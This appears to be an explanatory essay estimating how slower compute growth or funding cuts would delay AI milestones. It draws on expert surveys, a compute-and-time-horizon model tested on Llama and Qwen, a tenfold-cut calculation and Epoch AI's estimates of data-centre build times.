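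Respondents thought a slower fall in computing costs would have hurt AI progress the most. They thought researcher effort and algorithms mattered least, with funding and data in between. But the differences between inputs were fairly small, and the answers for each input varied widely. Grace and colleagues took the small differences as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the main driver of progress.

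They also warned that some people may have misunderstood the question, because far more than expected answered 0% or 100%. Someone who wrote 100, for example, might have meant that all progress would have been lost or that none would. The October 2025 journal version, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues under the same title, still puts computing costs first but no longer identifies which inputs mattered least.

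AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the median answers from an earlier round, in which 59 to 71 people answered about each input.

| Input | What respondents imagined | Median loss of progress, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher effort | Half as many researchers | 30% |
| Computing costs | A 5-fold fall in ten years instead of a 20-fold fall | 50% |
| Training data | Half the effort put into datasets | 40% |
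| Funding | Half the budget for university and company laboratories | 40% |
| Algorithms | Half as much progress | 50% |

Algorithms tied for most important input in 2016 but ranked among the least important in 2023. The 2016 samples were small, so the change may be noise, but by 2023 researchers had also seen how capable larger models could be.

Computing costs may have ranked first partly because the question about them described a bigger change. If costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold, a dollar buys a quarter as much calculation at the end of the decade, rather than half as much. Even so, the answers conflict with the Douglas and Verstyuk model, in which half the researchers would produce 43% less, while a quarter of the compute would reduce output by only 24%.

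Taken literally, the 2016 answer on funding implies that if half the money means 40% less progress, the field would need almost 17 years to get as far as it would have in ten. But AI Impacts let respondents decide what counted as progress, and some may have been thinking of the number of useful ideas or papers rather than the dates of results.

People working in industry, who have the most experience of expensive projects, were also less likely to answer. Grace and colleagues compared samples of respondents and non-respondents from 2023 and found that industry workers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents.

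AI Impacts ran another round of the survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The headline results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* concern the pace of progress and the effects of advanced AI, so they don't update the ranking of inputs. They do show how quickly researchers' opinions change. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the date by which respondents gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2047 to 2042 in about a year.

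Funding can also change researchers' pay, which is another reason why progress need not change in proportion to funding. The economist Austan Goolsbee found in 1998 that when the American government spends more on research, part of the money raises the pay of existing scientists and engineers. If a funder doubles a budget spent entirely on salaries and pay rises by 30%, the budget buys only 54% more work. Similarly, a cut would reduce the amount of work by a smaller proportion than the budget, provided pay fell and people stayed in the field.

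### A model of compute and time horizons

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) offers a more formal estimate. It uses the 50% time horizon, a measure from METR, which tests AI systems and employs Becker. METR records how long software tasks take skilled people, and an AI system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. Between 2019 and 2025 the longest horizon doubled about every seven months.

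In the model, the horizon Y depends on the training compute C and the efficiency of the training methods A. Methods that are twice as efficient have the same effect as twice the compute, so only the product matters:

Y = F(A × C)

Researchers improve the methods by running experiments, which use compute E. The yearly growth rate of A is proportional to:

E^λ / A^β

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly good ideas get harder to find. If E stayed the same, A would keep rising but ever more slowly. For A to grow at a steady rate, E^λ has to grow as fast as A^β, which gives:

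growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Both the horizon and OpenAI's total research compute grew at roughly constant rates over the period studied. In the model this is possible only if F is a power law, meaning that each doubling of A × C multiplies the horizon by the same factor. If training and experimental compute also grow at the same rate, then:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

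The exponent γ measures how strongly the horizon responds to training compute when the methods don't change. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at about 0.454, so ten times the compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. They cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these numbers, each doubling of compute produces about 0.89 doublings of the horizon.

The main conclusion doesn't depend on the exact numbers. If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the horizon also halves, so each doubling of the horizon takes twice as long.

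In the model, a smaller budget therefore has a very different effect from a budget that grows more slowly. Suppose the whole field had always had half as much compute but had increased it at the same rate. Methods would eventually improve as fast as they would have with the full amount, and every result would come one compute doubling later, or about six months at the pace of 2019–2025. A decade at that pace contains about 19 doublings, and the field would be only one doubling behind.

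That is far less than the seven years implied by the 2016 survey. The survey question on computing costs is closer to the model, because it was about costs falling half as far on a logarithmic scale. The median answer was 50% less progress, which is what the model would predict if cheaper chips had provided all the growth in compute. Higher spending provided some of that growth, so the model would predict a reduction of less than 50%.

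### The test on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues checked the power law with two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family were trained with nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute. They measured the Llama models' horizons on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does, and inferred other horizons from benchmark scores.

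If the power law holds, plotting the horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line, with the same slope for both families. A shared slope accounted for 91% of the variation in 30 data points, after allowing for differences in level between models and benchmarks. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models. Meta had trained its small and large Llama models on the same text, so the largest may have had too little text for its size. Adjusting for this raised the share of variation explained from 91% to 95%.

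Some flattening remained. If extra compute brings smaller and smaller gains, the remaining milestones need more compute than a straight-line trend would imply, so a slowdown could delay them much longer. In a version of the forecast that allows for this, the milestone for week-long tasks is reached seven years late instead of two.

The test supports the power law over a roughly ten-thousand-fold range of compute, but only for two families of models. It does not test whether experimental compute drives better methods, which is the more important assumption for a funding cut. The record from 2019 to 2025 is not enough to establish this either, because it contains no long slowdown. Growth in the number of researchers could also explain part of the trend over those years.

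The model also implies that methods became about 3.5 times as efficient each year, roughly twice the rate Hernandez and Brown found for image recognition. The 95% interval runs from about 2 to 37 times, so agreement with other estimates of around threefold only weakly supports this figure.

### How late the milestones would be

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030 in their forecast, as reported by The Information in September 2025. In these projections, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that chips would keep getting cheaper at the past rate.

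On this forecast, AI systems reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the earlier trend suggests. The delay for 80% reliability is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

Progress since then has been faster than the trend behind those dates. In May 2026, METR put the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which is about the longest horizon METR's tasks can reliably measure. The same month, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that METR's 80% horizon was doubling about every four months.

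A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/16), or about 3.4, doublings. At four months per doubling, this takes 13.5 months. If compute grows half as fast, each doubling takes eight months and the total rises to 27 months.

The same calculation shows why requiring higher reliability means a longer delay. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives 1.5 hours as the longest 80% horizon in April 2026, before METR added Claude Mythos Preview.

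| Reliability | Starting horizon | Doublings to reach 167 hours | Time at the recent pace | Time if compute growth halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 3.4 | 13.5 months | 27 months |
| 80% | 1.5 hours | 6.8 | 27 months | 54 months |

The 80% figures would be somewhat lower with the newer model as the starting point.

The forecasters the institute surveyed expected slower progress than this. The median expert gave even odds that a system would do eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of predictions, said 2028. Getting from 1.5 to eight hours takes only 2.4 doublings, or about ten months at the recent pace. These forecasts may reflect an expected compute shortage, but they could just as well reflect doubts about the benchmark or the trend.

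### Where the model could be wrong

In the model, compute is the only input to research on methods. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add researchers as a second input, with two-thirds of the weight. OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year. If staff kept growing at that rate while compute growth halved, the horizon's growth would fall by about 45% instead of 50%. In the example above, AI would then reach month-long tasks in about 25 months rather than 27. But a laboratory that lost funding would probably also hire fewer people, so 50% is the better estimate of the effect of less money.

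Whitfill and colleagues also say their model holds only until AI systems take over the research and improve the methods faster and faster without more compute. Researchers disagree about how likely this is. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 29% of 299 respondents thought it likely that AI doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, 47% thought it unlikely, and the rest gave roughly even odds.

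Field (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, found a similar split in interviews with 25 AI researchers. They broadly agreed that AI would go from assisting developers to doing the development itself, but disagreed about what would follow. If progress then became much faster, a funding cut would mainly postpone the start of the faster progress. Unlike in the Whitfill model, the delay might not keep growing for harder milestones.

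The recent speed-up is a problem for the model too. If doublings now take four months instead of seven, the model implies that compute has been doubling about 75% more often. If it has not, something else is contributing, such as a faster search for better methods or changes in how developers use compute after the main training run.

Whitfill and colleagues present their forecast mainly as an illustration. OpenAI has also increased its spending plans since September 2025, so the slowdown may start later than 2028 or be milder, which would shorten the forecast delays.

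### A sudden tenfold cut

A 2026 calculation based on the AI Futures Model considers a sudden loss of compute instead of slower growth. The model simulates AI systems gradually taking over AI research, so it accounts for the resulting acceleration, which Whitfill and colleagues leave out.

In this calculation, a company loses 90% of the compute it uses for experiments, automated researchers and final training runs. It then takes about six times as long (80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times) to get from one milestone to the next as a company that keeps its compute but stops adding to it.

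The calculation measures capability as the total training compute the company has used, weighted by how efficient its methods were at the time. Immediately after the cut, capability grows at a tenth of its previous rate. The company keeps its existing models and continues to find better methods, though more slowly. As the methods improve, the remaining compute achieves more, and the company recovers some of its speed.

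Suppose that having less compute slows research on methods by a factor of m, and that overall progress settles at N times slower than before. The company has a tenth of the compute but takes N times as long to reach each level of capability. By then its methods must be 10/N times as efficient as those of a company without the cut. If β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, the extra improvement slows research by a further factor of (10/N)^β. This gives:

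N = m × (10/N)^β, or N = (m × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

If m is 4 and β is 1, N is the square root of 40, or about 6.3. If ideas never got harder to find, N would equal m. If they got harder to find extremely quickly, N would be close to 10, because better methods could make up for little of the missing compute.

The original AI Futures Model multiplies all the training compute a company has ever used by the efficiency of its current methods. This treats a new method as if it also improved training runs that finished years ago, and it implies that a tenfold cut would slow progress by only half or less. Counting each unit of compute at the efficiency of the methods used at the time is more realistic, and it explains most of the difference.

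The sixfold figure may still be too low, since the calculation treats AI development as one endless training run. Companies sometimes start again from scratch, which would take far longer with a tenth of the compute. The calculation also relies partly on the same kind of judgement as the surveys, because its estimate of how strongly research depends on experiments comes from polling AI researchers. The timing of the cut makes only a small difference. If the cut comes two years before AI can fully automate coding, the median slowdown is about fivefold.

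The simple delay formula gives a much smaller effect for the same loss. Using Epoch AI's best guess for how fast methods improve, a laboratory with a tenth of its rivals' money is about ten months behind. The effect is smaller because that laboratory can use its rivals' methods, while the company in the 2026 calculation has to find its own. A cut that affected every laboratory would cause a delay closer to the one in the 2026 calculation.

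### How long it takes to build more compute

All these estimates assume that money turns into compute right away. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that the wait between receiving money and having the compute gets longer as laboratories grow, so compute would grow more slowly even if investors kept paying.

| How a laboratory gets more compute | Investment | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
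| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI's rough rule is that each tenfold increase in compute adds a year to the wait. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase all at once. They would rather fund a smaller step and see what the resulting products earn before deciding on the next one, so a longer wait for each step postpones the next decision.

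OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and the total was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI thinks longer waits would delay this until about 2035. The five-year delay assumes that the waits add up from one step to the next. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is less than two tenfold steps, so if each tenfold step added a year only once, the delay would be under two years.

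The rule is also uncertain. Elsewhere in the same essay, Epoch AI gives eight months per tenfold increase instead of a year, and considers four months plausible. Companies can sometimes build much faster, as when xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days instead of the one or two years typical for a project of that size. Laboratories could also keep expanding their largest training runs for another year or two by taking compute from other uses.

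Epoch AI is probably right that waits get longer, though the dates are doubtful. Extra money may therefore do little to speed up a result expected within the next year or two at a laboratory that already spends tens of billions of dollars.

### If investors pulled back

The largest spenders depend on investors to very different degrees. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. They have large profits from other businesses, so they could keep spending for some time if investors lost confidence in AI. OpenAI depends more on investors. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in new funding.

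If one laboratory lost half its money while the others kept growing, its progress would be delayed by about three to eight months, according to the delay formula. The dates of most milestones would hardly change, since another laboratory would reach them at about the same time.

A general retreat would have a larger effect, even if spending only stopped growing. Suppose the field's spending on compute had been growing 2.2-fold a year, like OpenAI's, and a dollar bought 1.5 times as much calculation each year, so that compute grew 3.3-fold a year. With flat spending, compute would grow only 1.5-fold a year, or about a third as many doublings per year. In the Whitfill model, getting from a 16-hour horizon to a month would then take about 40 months instead of 13.5, a delay of a little over two years. The delay would be longer if chipmakers also cut their research because they were selling less.

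The effects would take time to appear. A company that owns its chips keeps them when funding falls, as OpenAI did when it paused training in 2026. At the growth rates above, a company that halved its spending on new chips would still increase its compute by about 50% the following year, because each year's purchases have been much larger than the last. A laboratory that rents its chips is less protected, because it loses them when it can't pay.

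Laboratories could also cut experiments instead of the training of their next model, which might then arrive on time while later models are delayed. Whitfill and colleagues assume, following an Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI, that final training takes only about a tenth of research compute. If total research compute halved, a laboratory could keep its final training run the same size by cutting the compute for experiments by 56%.
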